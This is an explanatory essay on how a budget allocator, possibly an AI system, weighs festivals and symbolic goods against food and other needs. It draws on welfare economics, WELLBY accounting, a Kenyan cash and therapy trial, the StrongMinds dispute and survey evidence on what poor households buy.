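# When an AI allocator weighs morale and symbolic goods against material needs

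## The choice an allocator faces

An allocator divides a limited budget among uses and people. It might be a town council, the board of a charity, or an AI system that a relief office has put in charge of its spending. The same money can go to food, shelter and medical care, which keep people alive and well, or to festivals, monuments, honours and public messages of reassurance, which lift people's spirits or express something they care about. How to weigh these uses is a question for moral philosophy and for welfare economics, the branch of economics that ranks outcomes by how well off they leave people.

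A council can set a budget without stating what it is trying to achieve, but an AI system that searches for the best budget needs a definition of "best". The wording of that definition can decide between food and festivals before anyone has debated the choice. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) has already tested four AI models on dividing the social budgets of Spain and Germany.

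### Objectives and proxies

An optimizer is an allocator that searches for the division scoring highest on a stated objective, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible. The economist Paul Samuelson described the idea in a 1954 paper that helped to found the modern theory of public spending. Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician* recounts Samuelson's view that, with enough knowledge, one could always find the best decision by "scanning over all the attainable states of the world" and taking the one that a given ethical welfare function ranks highest. Samuelson conceded that no "omniscient calculating machine" existed to do the scanning. He also held that economics could not supply the welfare function, which could take as many forms as there are ethical views. Faster computers help with the scanning but not with choosing the function.

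An objective also needs data, and nobody can directly measure how well a person's life is going, so an allocator uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designers want. A satisfaction metric is a score based on what people report, such as their life satisfaction on a scale of 0 to 10, their approval of the mayor, or their rating of the relief office. A need metric is a score based on people's condition, regardless of what they report. Examples include the share of residents who have enough to eat, have a home, or are alive at the end of the year.

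Either kind of measure can mislead. A hungry woman who has stopped expecting help may rate her satisfaction at 6, and a well-fed man whose wife has just died may rate his at 2. A count of people fed may include some who sold their food parcels to pay the rent. How directly a satisfaction survey measures well-being depends on what one takes well-being to be. If a good life is one that the person living it is satisfied with, the survey measures it directly, though somewhat noisily. If a good life also requires health and nourishment, the survey gives only indirect evidence, which is useful only as long as reported satisfaction rises and falls with the person's actual condition.

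### Needs, symbols and morale

A material need is something whose lack causes serious harm, whatever the person wants. The philosopher Peter Smith (2009), in *What's the difference between wants and needs?*, gives the example of a child who needs zinc in her diet but cannot want it because she has never heard of it, while a person can badly want an iPhone and come to no harm without one.

Ordinary speech also uses "need" broadly. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, contrasts the need for a toothbrush, a friend or rent money, which carries real weight in moral and political argument, with the need for a match to light a cigarette or money to buy a vacation home. On Colton's analysis, a person has a need for something when the expected quality of their life depends on it in a certain way. The first group includes friendship, which is not a material good, so people may seriously need more than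 the goods a relief office can hand out.

A symbolic good is something people value for what it expresses or stands for. Survivors of a flood may want a monument to the victims even though it won't protect anyone from flooding. Some symbolic goods are objects, like the monument. Others are acts, such as a vigil, a march or a vow, and are usually called "expressive". Martyrdom is the extreme case. *Symbolic Value* (Adams, 1997) describes it as testifying to a belief and giving up a great deal to do so. The philosopher Robert Nozick called what such acts yield "symbolic utility", which the essay *Nozick's Dilemma* explains as the utility that comes from performing the act.

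Morale is the confidence and spirits of a group, valued for itself or for the effort it sustains. A morale good raises morale but need not symbolize anything, as with a film show for tired nurses. A war memorial can mean a great deal to people even if it leaves every visitor sadder. A founding-day festival probably both raises morale and has symbolic meaning. The distinction matters for measurement because a satisfaction metric detects improved morale but may miss a symbolic good that people value even though it doesn't make them happier.

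The United States government faced such a choice in January 1942, weeks after it entered the Second World War, when the commissioner of baseball, Kenesaw Landis, asked the president whether the professional game should continue. Roosevelt (1942), in *Letter on Professional Baseball During Wartime*, answered that it should, but left the final decision to Landis and the club owners. He wrote that people would be working longer and harder than ever and ought to have a chance to take their minds off their work, and that a game lasted two to two and a half hours and cost very little. He estimated that 5,000 or 6,000 players on 300 teams would provide recreation for at least 20 million people, which works out to more than 3,000 people for each player.

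Not everyone accepted this calculation, and Bazer and Culbertson (2002), in *When FDR Said 'Play Ball'*, quote a letter to the *New York Times* from May 1942 insisting that the country needed "all the manpower available". Roosevelt agreed with much of this. He had said in his own letter that players of military age should go into the services even if the quality of the teams suffered, and shortly before his death in 1945 he told reporters that he favoured baseball so long as it did not use healthy people who could be doing more useful work in the war. He was therefore defending a morale good that relied largely on resources the war effort could spare. An allocator dividing cash cannot make the same argument, because any dollar spent on a festival could have been spent on food.

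### Why a festival can look cheap

The president's sum works because one game can entertain many people at once. Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use of it leaves no less for others, and non-excludable when it is hard to keep people from using it. A public good has both properties, and a private good has neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives food, clothes and flats as standard examples of private goods. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally cannot eat it, but they can both enjoy the same symphony.

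In a 1955 follow-up paper, Samuelson added the examples that his first paper had lacked. The private good, Hammond notes, was bread, and the public goods were national defence and an outdoor circus. The circus passage, reprinted in KEI's *Social Goods*, states the difference in equations. Let X be the total supply of a good, and let two people consume the amounts x1 and x2. For bread, x1 + x2 = X, so more for one person means less for the other. For the circus, x1 = X and x2 = X, so each person gets the whole show.

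This changes the test for whether a good is worth its cost. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up for something. A loaf is worth baking if one buyer's willingness to pay exceeds the cost of baking it. For a public good, the *sum* of everyone's willingness to pay has to exceed the cost. Suppose Bob and Sally would each give up $100 for a local radio station that costs $150. Neither would pay for it alone, but the station is worth its cost because they would give up $200 between them.

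Points of satisfaction can be added up in the same way as dollars. A festival that costs the same for a thousand people as for ten thousand gets cheaper per person as the town grows, and a food parcel does not. So a tiny gain to each of very many people can add up to more than a large gain to each of a few. This reasoning combines a fact about festivals with a value judgment, and the two are easy to confuse. The fact is that the festival costs no more when more people come. Whoever writes the objective makes the judgment that ten people's gains of 0.1 count for as much as one person's gain of 1.0.

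Many real goods are neither purely public nor purely private. Once a town square is crowded enough, each new arrival spoils someone else's view. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out that a parade is a public good for people in the tall buildings along the route and a private one for people who have to buy a seat in the stands. Some symbolic goods are private, such as a medal, which goes to one person and would lose most of its point if everyone had one. Some public goods also serve material needs. Clean air and protection from contagious disease benefit everyone in a district at once, so they have the same advantage as a festival when an allocator adds up benefits across people. The conflict is sharpest when the symbolic good is public and the unmet need is for something as private as food.

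### A town with $100,000

A simple, invented example shows the conflict. A town has 10,000 residents, 1,000 of whom lack food, and a monthly relief budget of $100,000. A food package costs $100 per person per month and raises its recipient's satisfaction by 1.0 on a scale of 0 to 10. A festival costs $30,000 and raises every resident's satisfaction by 0.1 for the month. The town can hold at most one festival a month.

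The budget is exactly enough to feed everyone who is hungry. If the allocator pays for the festival, $70,000 remains, which buys 700 packages.

| Division of the budget | Hungry residents who get food | Hungry residents who do not | Total gain in satisfaction (points, for one month) | Average gain per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Festival, then food | 700 | 300 | 1,700 | 0.17 |

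A point of satisfaction costs $100 through food and $30 through the festival. An allocator that maximizes a satisfaction metric will therefore fund the festival and leave 300 people without food. The festival also raises those 300 people's satisfaction by 0.1, so they count as a small gain in the allocator's score.

With a need metric, the answer reverses. The share of residents with enough to eat rises from 90% to 100% if all the money goes to food, but only to 97% if the festival goes ahead. An optimizer maximizing that share would reject the festival at $30,000 and also at $500, since $500 feeds five people. It would do so even if the festival were the best day of the year for everyone in town.

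The satisfaction result depends heavily on the size of the town, even when hungry residents' need stays the same. With N residents, the festival's cost per point is $30,000 divided by 0.1 × N, or $300,000 / N. At 1,000 residents that is $300, and food is the better buy. Food and the festival cost the same per point at 3,000 residents, and at 100,000 the festival costs only $3 per point.

The result also depends on the estimated effects. In the town of 10,000, the festival loses its advantage if it raises satisfaction by less than 0.03 per person instead of 0.1, and those two figures would be hard to distinguish with an ordinary survey. It also loses its advantage if a food package is worth more than about 3.3 points to the person who gets it. A month without enough food could plausibly be at least that bad, but the optimizer's only information about that harm is an estimate of 1.0 based on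 people's self-reports.

The fear that rulers will buy contentment with shows is known by the phrase "bread and circuses." It comes from *Satire X*, in which the Roman poet Juvenal complained early in the second century AD that a people who had once handed out high office and legions now longed for only those two things. The bread was itself a material good, a basic grain ration that, as the historian Bret Devereaux (2024) points out in *Collections*, was too small to feed a household on its own. For an allocator, a bread-and-circuses failure means raising contentment instead of meeting the needs that contentment was supposed to indicate. Whether spending on a festival is such a failure depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted satisfaction for its own sake, the optimizer did what they asked. It failed if they wanted people to have enough to eat and used satisfaction as the sign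 of it, because it found a cheaper way to raise satisfaction without meeting that need.

### Where the disagreement lies

There are four main positions on what the town's allocator should do. The first is that it should maximize reported well-being, so the festival is money well spent if the survey figures are sound. The second is that it should fund what residents would themselves choose or pay for, whatever the effect on their survey answers. The third is that it should set a needs floor, a level of need fulfilment the town must reach before money goes to anything else, which rules out the festival while anyone is hungry. The fourth is that the example draws too sharp a contrast, because ceremony, recognition and shared celebration are themselves needs or help people meet their other needs.

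This disagreement is partly about values, and no survey will settle that part. It is also about three questions of fact: whether reported satisfaction tracks people's actual condition; how festivals and spectacles affect well-being, output and protest; and whether optimizing hard for a satisfaction score widens the gap between the score and people's actual condition.

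## The case for maximizing reported well-being

Supporters of this position would let the town hold its festival, provided the survey figures are sound. They think food and festivals have the same purpose, to make people's lives go better, and that the people living those lives are the best judges of whether they do. In *Happiness* (2005), the economist Richard Layard argues that we can explain why health and income matter, for example because illness hurts and poverty wears people down. He thinks we can give no further reason why it matters that people feel good about their lives, and that we don't need one. If he is right, food has no special claim on a budget, and spending on it should be judged, like spending on a festival, by what it does for people.

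The behavioural scientist Paul Dolan, in *Happiness by Design* (2014), defines happiness as feelings of pleasure and purpose over time, and argues that people often mispredict what will bring them these feelings. This is a reason to look at how people's lives went after a change instead of asking them beforehand what they want. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group founded by the philosopher Michael Plant, applies this thinking to charitable giving. In 2021 it argued that donors who want to do as much good as possible must compare unlike things in a single "currency", and proposed units of self-reported happiness and life satisfaction.

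Reported well-being gives an allocator a common unit for comparing meals, hospital beds and concerts, which otherwise have none. An official who trades them off by judgment is applying an exchange rate that nobody else can inspect. Self-reports also capture losses that a count of goods leaves out. The World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report Summary 2026* associates becoming unemployed with an average drop of 0.7 points in life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale, the same as becoming widowed. A job provides more than wages, and Orkin and Ridley's *Psychology and Cash Transfers* describes a study of refugees in Bangladesh in which doing paid work improved mental health four times as much as receiving the same money without working. A metric based on income alone would have scored the two as equal.

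Supporters expect hungry people to be unhappy, so they think an allocator that maximizes satisfaction would still spend heavily on food in most towns.

### From a survey answer to a WELLBY

The British government has turned this idea into an accounting method. Its unit is the WELLBY, one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) explains how civil servants can use it when comparing a proposal's costs and benefits.

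The raw material is a question that the Office for National Statistics puts to a large sample of people: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" An answer of 0 means "not at all" and 10 means "completely". An analyst estimates how far a policy moves the average answer, ideally from a randomized trial, and then multiplies by the number of people affected and the number of years the change lasts:

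WELLBYs = change in points × people × years

The last step converts the total into money at £13,000 per WELLBY, in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. In HM Treasury's example, a policy raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years. That is worth 0.2 × £13,000, or £2,600, per person per year.

The price of a WELLBY is a compromise between two methods. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* sets the lower end to fit the value that the government already places on a year of life in good health, and takes the upper end from research on people's willingness to pay for changes in life satisfaction. The price therefore relies partly on what people would pay, although analysts often use WELLBYs because they distrust such figures.

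A case from the English water industry shows how far the two methods can differ. Researchers working for the company Anglian Water matched people's life-satisfaction answers to records of actual floods. From their results, HM Treasury puts the harm from sewage flooding inside a home at about £145,000 per property. A survey that asked customers to value a reduced risk of flooding had produced a figure of about £101,500. The well-being figure was also higher for the other two kinds of flood compared. HM Treasury suggests the reason may be that the well-being figures came from customers who had been through a flood, while the survey described a hypothetical one. Supporters of the WELLBY would say that people who have experienced a flood are the ones to ask.

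The government kept the method when it last rewrote its appraisal rules. In February 2026 HM Treasury published a much shorter edition of *The Green Book* (2026), the main manual for such decisions. The new edition defines the WELLBY and refers readers to the supplementary guidance for its value. In June the Labour MP Peter Lamb asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update that guidance. Her answer, in Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026), cited the 2021 text and announced no revision. HM Treasury's *Green Book* web page, begun in 2013, lists only one later change, which dates from October 2026 and concerns discounting (giving less weight to costs and benefits further in the future).

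British practice is still far from maximizing WELLBYs. HM Treasury tells officials that no single summary figure can settle whether a proposal is good value, and that they must also consider risk, effects they cannot price, and who gains and loses. The World Wellbeing Movement, a charity, wants the government to go further. In *Wellbeing and the Budget*, an October 2026 report to which Layard contributed, it proposes "a measurably happier UK" as the test of a budget and complains that officials use the Treasury guidance in a "limited and inconsistent way".

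### The town's festival in WELLBYs

The town's all-food budget produces 83 WELLBYs (1,000 points for a twelfth of a year), and the budget with the festival produces 142. At the Treasury's price per WELLBY, these gains are worth about £1.1 million and £1.8 million. The budget with the festival still ranks higher, because multiplying both totals by the same price cannot change their order.

The festival plan produces a higher total because its small benefit reaches all 10,000 residents. Each of the 300 residents left unfed gets 0.1 points from the festival instead of 1.0 from food, so together they are 270 points worse off than under the food-only plan. The other 9,700 residents each gain 0.1, or 970 points in total, which puts the festival plan 700 points ahead.

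Adding up points in this way follows from a principle many people find attractive. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* describes it as the classical utilitarian approach, in which every individual counts equally and every point on the scale is equally valuable. A supporter can also point out that ordinary government works this way. Towns light parks and resurface roads, which benefits nearly everyone a little, while some residents are badly off, and few people think all of that money should have gone to the worst-off.

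A supporter can also question the figures, which is probably the better reply. The World Wellbeing Movement calls the fall of 0.2 points in average British life satisfaction between 2019 and 2025 "quite substantial". The invented festival lifts everyone by half that amount for a whole month. HM Treasury warns that life satisfaction answers are likely to reflect a one-off event only if the survey comes very soon afterwards. It suggests measuring people's feelings at the time instead, but has no standard money value for them. If the lift fades after three days of a thirty-day month, the festival produces 100 points, against 300 from the same $30,000 spent on food, and the lift would have to last nine days to match the food.

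Some supporters would also give extra weight to people whose lives are going badly. In December 2026 the World Wellbeing Movement's *Wellbeing and the 10 Year Plan* called on the government to reduce "happiness poverty" as well as to raise well-being overall. In the town, a point for a hungry resident would have to count 4.5 times as much as a point for anyone else before the all-food budget won. (The threshold is this high because the hungry enjoy the festival too, so the extra weight also applies to their 0.1.)

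The Green Book contains weights for poorer households, but they don't transfer easily to WELLBYs. To calculate a group's weight, HM Treasury divides the national median income by the group's median income and raises the result to the power 1.3. A pound for a group on half the national median therefore counts about 2.5 times as much as a pound for a group on the median. The justification is that an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. A measured gain in life satisfaction should already reflect that, so anyone who wants to weight WELLBYs needs a separate moral reason to favour the worse off.

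### Cash against therapy in Kenya

No one has run the town's experiment, but a trial in rural Kenya comes fairly close. *The Comparative Impact of Cash Transfers and a Psychotherapy Program* (Haushofer, Mudida and Shapiro, 2020) compared giving poor people money with giving them psychotherapy. If there were a cheap way to raise satisfaction without improving people's material condition, therapy would be a good candidate.

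J-PAL's *The Impact of Cash Transfers and Psychotherapy on Well-being in Kenya* describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 233 villages to four groups and surveyed 5,756 low-income households. They offered 540 households cash worth $485, about 20 months of one person's consumption. Another 525 got a therapy programme of five 90-minute individual sessions, in which community health workers taught ways of handling stress and practical problems. A further 493 got both, and a comparison group of 1,703 got neither. The researchers also surveyed recipients' neighbours in some villages to look for side effects.

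A year later, the households that had received cash consumed 20% more per month and owned 47% more in assets than the comparison group. They also scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on an index of psychological well-being. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average. If it is about 2 points on a 0 to 10 scale, 0.23 standard deviations is a little under half a point.) Therapy alone had no measurable effect on consumption or well-being, even among people who had been in distress at the start. The World Bank's *Maybe money can buy happiness* points out that therapy also cost more than the cash.

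So the satisfaction and need metrics agreed, and an allocator maximizing either would have chosen cash. The researchers also checked whether people were answering to please them. They told some members of the comparison group that they expected high scores and others that they expected low ones, and the answers did not differ.

Households that got both cash and therapy, however, gained 0.39 standard deviations in life satisfaction, against 0.21 for cash alone. On the wider index of well-being, they gained 0.27 against 0.23. The choice of survey question can therefore also change the budget, since an allocator scored on life satisfaction would have a strong case for adding therapy, while one scored on the index would have almost none.

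The trial is limited evidence about therapy in general. The same programme had helped Kenyan women who had experienced gender-based violence, but that study measured results after three months, and its participants shared a specific problem. In the later trial, some health workers appeared to get large improvements, while most did not. Unlike a festival for the town, therapy treats one person at a time, so its cost grows with every patient. The trial therefore tested whether an allocator could raise spirits more cheaply than by giving people money, but it did not test the advantage of reaching many people at once.

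### The dispute over StrongMinds

The Happier Lives Institute reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a different programme, the charity StrongMinds, which treats depression in sub-Saharan Africa through group therapy. In 2021 it estimated that a dollar given to StrongMinds did 12 times as much for well-being as a dollar given to GiveDirectly, which hands out cash. The uncertainty range was 4 to 24 times.

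GiveWell, a larger and older charity evaluator, disagreed. In March 2023 its researcher Alex Cohen estimated that StrongMinds was about 25% as cost-effective as the programmes GiveWell would otherwise fund. Among other changes, Cohen lowered the Institute's estimate of the benefit to patients' relatives and made a deduction for the chance that patients exaggerate their recovery to please interviewers. GiveWell acknowledged that these adjustments were subjective and that it had found little evidence for their size. In a reply, Joel McGuire, a researcher at the Institute, compared the two estimates of the benefit of one course of treatment, which were 1.8 WELLBYs from GiveWell and 10.5 from the Institute.

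An outside critique, *StrongMinds should not be a top rated charity yet*, raised more basic doubts, objecting that the charity had published no follow-up results for most of its patients and had dropped plans for a randomized trial.

The Happier Lives Institute later lowered its estimate of StrongMinds' cost-effectiveness. In an early version of its *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023), it predicted that the estimate would fall by about 25% or more. In November 2024, after an update with new data and methods, it put StrongMinds at 40 WELLBYs per $1,000 ($25 per WELLBY), or 5.3 times as cost-effective as cash. It repeated this figure on its July 2025 page on the charity.

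| Estimate | WELLBYs per $1,000 to StrongMinds | Multiple of cash |
|---|---|---|
| Happier Lives Institute, 2021 | | 12 |
| GiveWell, 2023 | 17 | 2.3 |
| Happier Lives Institute, 2023 | 62 | |
| Happier Lives Institute, 2024 | 40 | 5.3 |

Even GiveWell's sceptical estimate put StrongMinds ahead of cash transfers when measured in WELLBYs. GiveWell ranked the charity low because it compared it with its other programmes, many of which prevent deaths, and surveys of living people cannot measure the value of preventing a death. The Happier Lives Institute itself later added the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, as a second top recommendation.

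The Kenyan result does not refute these estimates. StrongMinds treats people with depression, in groups and at a low cost per patient, while the Kenyan programme offered individual sessions to poor households in general. Orkin and Ridley think differences in who gets treated are a general problem when comparing therapy with cash. Therapy trials, unlike cash trials, usually select people who have the most to gain, and the few studies that compare the two in one population have mixed results. They think the evidence does not yet show whether therapy or cash is the more cost-effective way to improve well-being.

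The town's festival costs $360 per WELLBY and its food packages cost $1,200. The Institute's 2024 figures imply that cash for very poor households costs only about $133 per WELLBY, largely because people can invest the money and the benefits last for years. If the town had an option that good, an allocator maximizing WELLBYs would prefer it to both the festival and the food packages. The festival would be as cost-effective as the cash only in a town of about 27,000 people. So the festival ranks first partly because it is being compared with a month's food, which has no measured effect after the month is over.

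### Is every point the same size?

All of these sums assume that a point is always worth the same. HM Treasury states the assumption as meaning that moving from 3 to 4 adds as much to a person's well-being as moving from 7 to 8, and that a one-point change means the same for everybody.

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang criticized comparisons of average reported happiness in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). A person who answers 8 is presumably happier than when she answered 7, but the answers don't show by how much. Suppose everyone in one village answers 5, while half of a second village answers 3 and half answers 8. The second village has the higher average, 5.5. But if the steps at the bottom of the scale are much larger than those at the top, the first village is happier on average. Bond and Lang showed that real data almost never meet the conditions needed to rule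 out such a reversal. They reversed the standard results in nine well-known areas of happiness research by changing the step sizes in ways they considered plausible.

Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020) that a reversal usually requires people to use the scale very unevenly, and that the available evidence suggests they use it in roughly even steps. In German survey data, they found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they examined.

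Suppose the town's hungry residents answer around 3 and everyone else around 7. The all-food budget wins if a step near 3 is worth more than 4.5 steps near 7. If the value of a step falls at a steady rate up the scale, the step from 0 to 1 would then have to be worth nearly 30 times the step from 9 to 10. That is a large difference, so uneven steps alone probably don't reverse the result in favor of the festival, though a smaller difference combined with a slightly smaller festival effect could. Uneven steps matter less when comparing cash with therapy, because both go mainly to people with low scores.

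People also use satisfaction scales differently. Someone who always answers a point too high doesn't distort the results, because analysts compare changes, but someone who squeezes every experience into the range from 4 to 6 will barely change her answer when her life improves greatly. In a big sample such habits largely cancel out, unless they are more common in one group. If hungry people tend to squeeze the scale and well-fed people don't, the allocator will consistently undervalue food, and a larger survey won't help. Bond and Lang tested whether groups use happiness scales in the same way and consistently found that they do not. Researchers can estimate the size of the error by asking everyone to rate the same described life and comparing the answers. An allocator that relies on satisfaction scores should have that check for hungry people in particular, because its choice between food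 and festivals depends on their scores.

### Flourishing as an objective for AI

Researchers are now proposing well-being as a goal for AI systems. Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre lists how best to write algorithms that optimize well-being among its research topics in its *Annual Report 26* (2026). In *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), Ruan, Teubner and Bremen argue that human flourishing should be a primary test of success for AI, alongside narrower measures such as engagement and financial return, which they consider necessary but not sufficient. Their proposed measure, "Return on Flourishing", is what a system adds to flourishing relative to its costs and risks.

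Unlike WELLBY maximization, the proposal by Ruan and colleagues covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary dimensions of flourishing, and combines self-reports with administrative and behavioural data. They also want "non-compensatory" safeguards, meaning that a gain in one dimension cannot make up for an unacceptable loss in another. If the designers counted 300 people going hungry as such a loss, no amount of festival enjoyment could outweigh it. They leave the weights and limits to democratic decision and further testing, and say their measure is not yet ready to serve as an AI system's reward function, the score the system learns to maximize.

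## The case for following what people would choose or pay for

Most welfare economists argue that an allocator should respect the trade-offs people would make for themselves, including those in favour of a wedding or a parade, because people know their own lives better than an official or an optimizer does. Families who raise money for a war memorial, for example, may want it even though they know it will make them sadder, and most welfare economists would respect that choice. On this view, a person is better off when she gets more of what she prefers, even if her answers to a satisfaction survey stay the same.

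HM Treasury's *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* distinguishes a measure of social welfare that adds up citizens' own preferences from one that reflects an official view of what is best for them, and warns that the two can lead to different numbers. It also quotes the economist Lucas, who argues for relying on markets on the practical ground that anyone can check a market price, whereas a model of people's welfare leaves much of the decision to analysts with "limited accountability".

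### Samuelson's condition

Adding up everyone's willingness to pay shows whether a festival is worth holding at all. Samuelson's condition applies the same test to its size: keep adding to a public good until the cost of one more unit equals the total that everyone together would pay for that unit. For n residents,

MB1 + MB2 + … + MBn = MC

where MB is the most a given resident would pay for one more unit and MC is what that unit costs.

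Suppose the town's festival can run for any number of evenings at $10,000 an evening.

| Evening | Average resident would pay | All 10,000 residents would pay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.60 | $16,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $1.30 | $13,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $1.10 | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | $0.80 | $8,000 | $10,000 |

The town should stop after three evenings. That festival costs $30,000 and is worth $40,000 to residents, or $4 each on average. A fourth evening would cost another $10,000 but add only $8,000 in value, even though four evenings would still be worth more in total than they cost ($48,000 against $40,000). People's reasons for valuing the festival don't affect the calculation, so a resident who never goes but likes the town to mark its founding counts in the same way as one who comes for the music.

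It is hard to get honest answers about what people would pay. As Hammond recounts, Samuelson saw that people can hide what a public good is worth to them and hope that others will pay for it. If the town charges residents according to their answers, someone who would pay $8 gains by saying $1, while if it charges nothing, someone who wants the good gains by saying $800. Samuelson considered indoctrinating everyone to answer truthfully, but that would hardly work.

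Later economists designed charges under which residents do best by saying truthfully what the festival is worth to them. In one scheme, a resident pays only if her answer changes the decision, and the charge equals the net loss that change causes everyone else. In a town of 10,000, almost nobody's answer changes the decision, so the scheme raises very little money and the town must fund the festival some other way.

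### Choosing what everyone likes less

Economists also have a formal argument against overriding preferences. It relies on the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the first is better. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, proved that any rule will sometimes break this principle if it gives weight to something besides individual welfare and responds smoothly to small changes in the amount of one good that everyone wants.

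The proof starts with a rule that ranks plan A above plan B even though every resident is equally well off under both. If every resident also receives a small sum of money under plan B, everyone prefers B. But if the sum is small enough, the rule still selects A, because it responds smoothly to money.

A need metric can favor an option that everyone likes less. Suppose a hungry woman considers a $100 food package and $80 in cash equally good, because she would spend some of the cash on her son's school fees. If the town gives her $81 instead of the package, she is slightly better off and the other residents have $19 to share, so everyone prefers the cash. An allocator maximizing the share of residents with enough to eat would still give her the package if she would skip some meals with the cash. Kaplow and Shavell had such cases in mind, since their targets include the view that policy should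 aim at people's capabilities (what they are able to do and be) instead of their utilities.

The same objection applies to a satisfaction metric. If everyone in the town preferred a memorial that would lower their reported satisfaction, the optimizer would not build it. So the theorem supports the welfare economist's case against the WELLBY as well as against the food count, as long as "welfare" means getting what one prefers.

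In 2003 Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang objected that the theorem covers only one society with one fixed set of preferences. Without further assumptions, it allows different societies to combine people's utilities in different ways for reasons other than welfare. One town might give its poorest residents extra weight because of an old injustice, without overruling a unanimous preference. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but called the point irrelevant to their purpose, because the ideas of fairness they were criticizing consider more than utilities even within a single society.

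The theorem doesn't settle the choice between the festival and food, because the town isn't unanimous. The 300 people who would go unfed presumably prefer food. Nothing in the proof says how much their preference should count against everyone else's, and a rule that gave it a hundred times the normal weight would satisfy the Pareto principle. What the proof does exclude is feeding people for their own good when they, and everyone else, would rather the money went elsewhere. (The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubts that a man who wants a monument more than food has an equal claim on others to provide it, to which one reply is to give him cash.)

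### What poor households buy

Banerjee and Duflo (2007) found in *The Economic Lives of the Poor* that hungry people do not always put food first, so conflicts between people's needs and their own preferences matter. They used household surveys from 13 countries to study how people living on less than about $1 a day, adjusted for local prices, spend their money. In most of the countries, those in rural areas spent between 56% and 78% of their budget on food.

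Festivals and ceremonies were a major expense in some places. In Udaipur, a poor district in the Indian state of Rajasthan, more than 99% of extremely poor households had spent money on a wedding, a funeral or a religious festival in the past year. The median household spent 10% of its annual budget on them. In South Africa 90% of extremely poor households spent something on festivals, and in Pakistan, Indonesia and Côte d'Ivoire more than half did. The share of the budget was only 3.3% in Pakistan. In Panama, Guatemala and Nicaragua few households reported any festival spending. Some of the difference arises because only the Udaipur survey asked separately about food bought for a festival.

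Other entertainment seems to take the place of festivals in some countries. Nobody in the Udaipur sample of the extremely poor owned a television and only 11% had a radio, while nearly a quarter of extremely poor rural households in Guatemala had a television. But the pattern doesn't always hold, since poor people in cities own far more televisions than those in the countryside and don't spend less on festivals.

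Banerjee and Duflo calculate that a typical poor household in Udaipur could spend up to 30% more on food if it gave up alcohol, tobacco and festivals. The true figure must be somewhat lower, because part of the festival money already buys food. Yet only 57% of the extremely poor there said their household had enough to eat throughout the year, and in 37% of their households the adults had at some point gone a whole day without a meal.

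The two economists later attributed some of this to a need for a pleasant life. In a passage in Techsangam's *For the poor, what could possibly be more important than food?* (2011), they suggest that this need may explain why Indians have been spending less on food as televisions, phone calls and small luxuries have become available in remote villages. Their book *Poor Economics* (2011) describes a Moroccan man who didn't have enough to eat but told them that television was more important than food.

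People also give up nourishment to eat particular foods. Atkin (2016), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, compared Indian families who had moved between states with neighbours in the same village or city block, who faced the same prices. The data came from about 240,000 households surveyed in 1983 and 1987–88, when nearly two thirds consumed fewer calories than the official standard for an adequate diet. For the same spending on food, migrants got 1.6% fewer calories on average, because they kept buying the foods of their home state even where these were expensive.

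The gap was larger than average for some migrants. It was 7.2% when husband and wife had both moved to a place where their home diet was poor value for money, and still above 5% among the undernourished. If these households had shared their neighbours' tastes, the proportion below the calorie standard would have fallen from 57% to 46%. Atkin also cites the Bengal famine of 1943, in which at least 1.5 million people died. The official inquiry found that wheat spoiled in grain stores because people used to rice would not take it.

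### Are these choices mistakes?

Atkin tested in several ways whether ignorance explained the migrants' diet, and concluded that culture was the most likely cause. Families who had moved at least 20 years earlier still bought more of their old foods and still lost calories where those foods were expensive. The calorie gap also appeared when only one spouse had moved, so that the other already knew the local food, and it was larger when the head of the household could read. Migrants cut back on home foods where buying them meant losing the most calories, which suggests that they understood the trade-off. Atkin leaves open whether families also underestimate the damage that a poor diet does to health years later. If they do, part of the gap is a loss and not simply a measure of how much they value their food.

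In one of the tests, the gap was larger when only the husband had moved than when only the wife had, even though women do most of the buying and cooking in Indian homes. Atkin takes this as a sign that husbands have more say. A household's purchases may therefore show what the husband prefers, while his wife and his children, who haven't chosen anything, go short of calories too. An allocator that infers a family's preferences from its shopping will miss this.

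Ceremonies are harder to judge. *Poverty and Public Celebrations in Rural India* (2001), a study of South Indian villages, describes them both as a way to maintain a family's reputation and mutual obligations and as competitions for status. A poor family that relies on its neighbours in a bad year has good reason to pay to maintain its reputation and those obligations. But if every family spent half as much on weddings to compete for status, their ranking would stay the same. Each family can be spending sensibly and still welcome a limit on what everyone spends. Wedding spending therefore overstates what weddings are worth to the village as a whole, though nobody has shown by how much.

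Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object more broadly to building AI systems around what people choose. They argue that people often choose against their own stated aims, as when someone who values sleep watches videos late into the night, and that a system trained on those choices will reproduce the failure. They propose that AI should aim to be competent while staying accurate, honest and lawful, and should adapt to local values only within those limits. But a festival breaches none of these limits, and where people disagree about the goal itself, Kazeev and Phan treat the choice as a legitimate matter of values. Their argument supports asking people what they would want if they knew the facts more than it supports overruling them about ceremonies.

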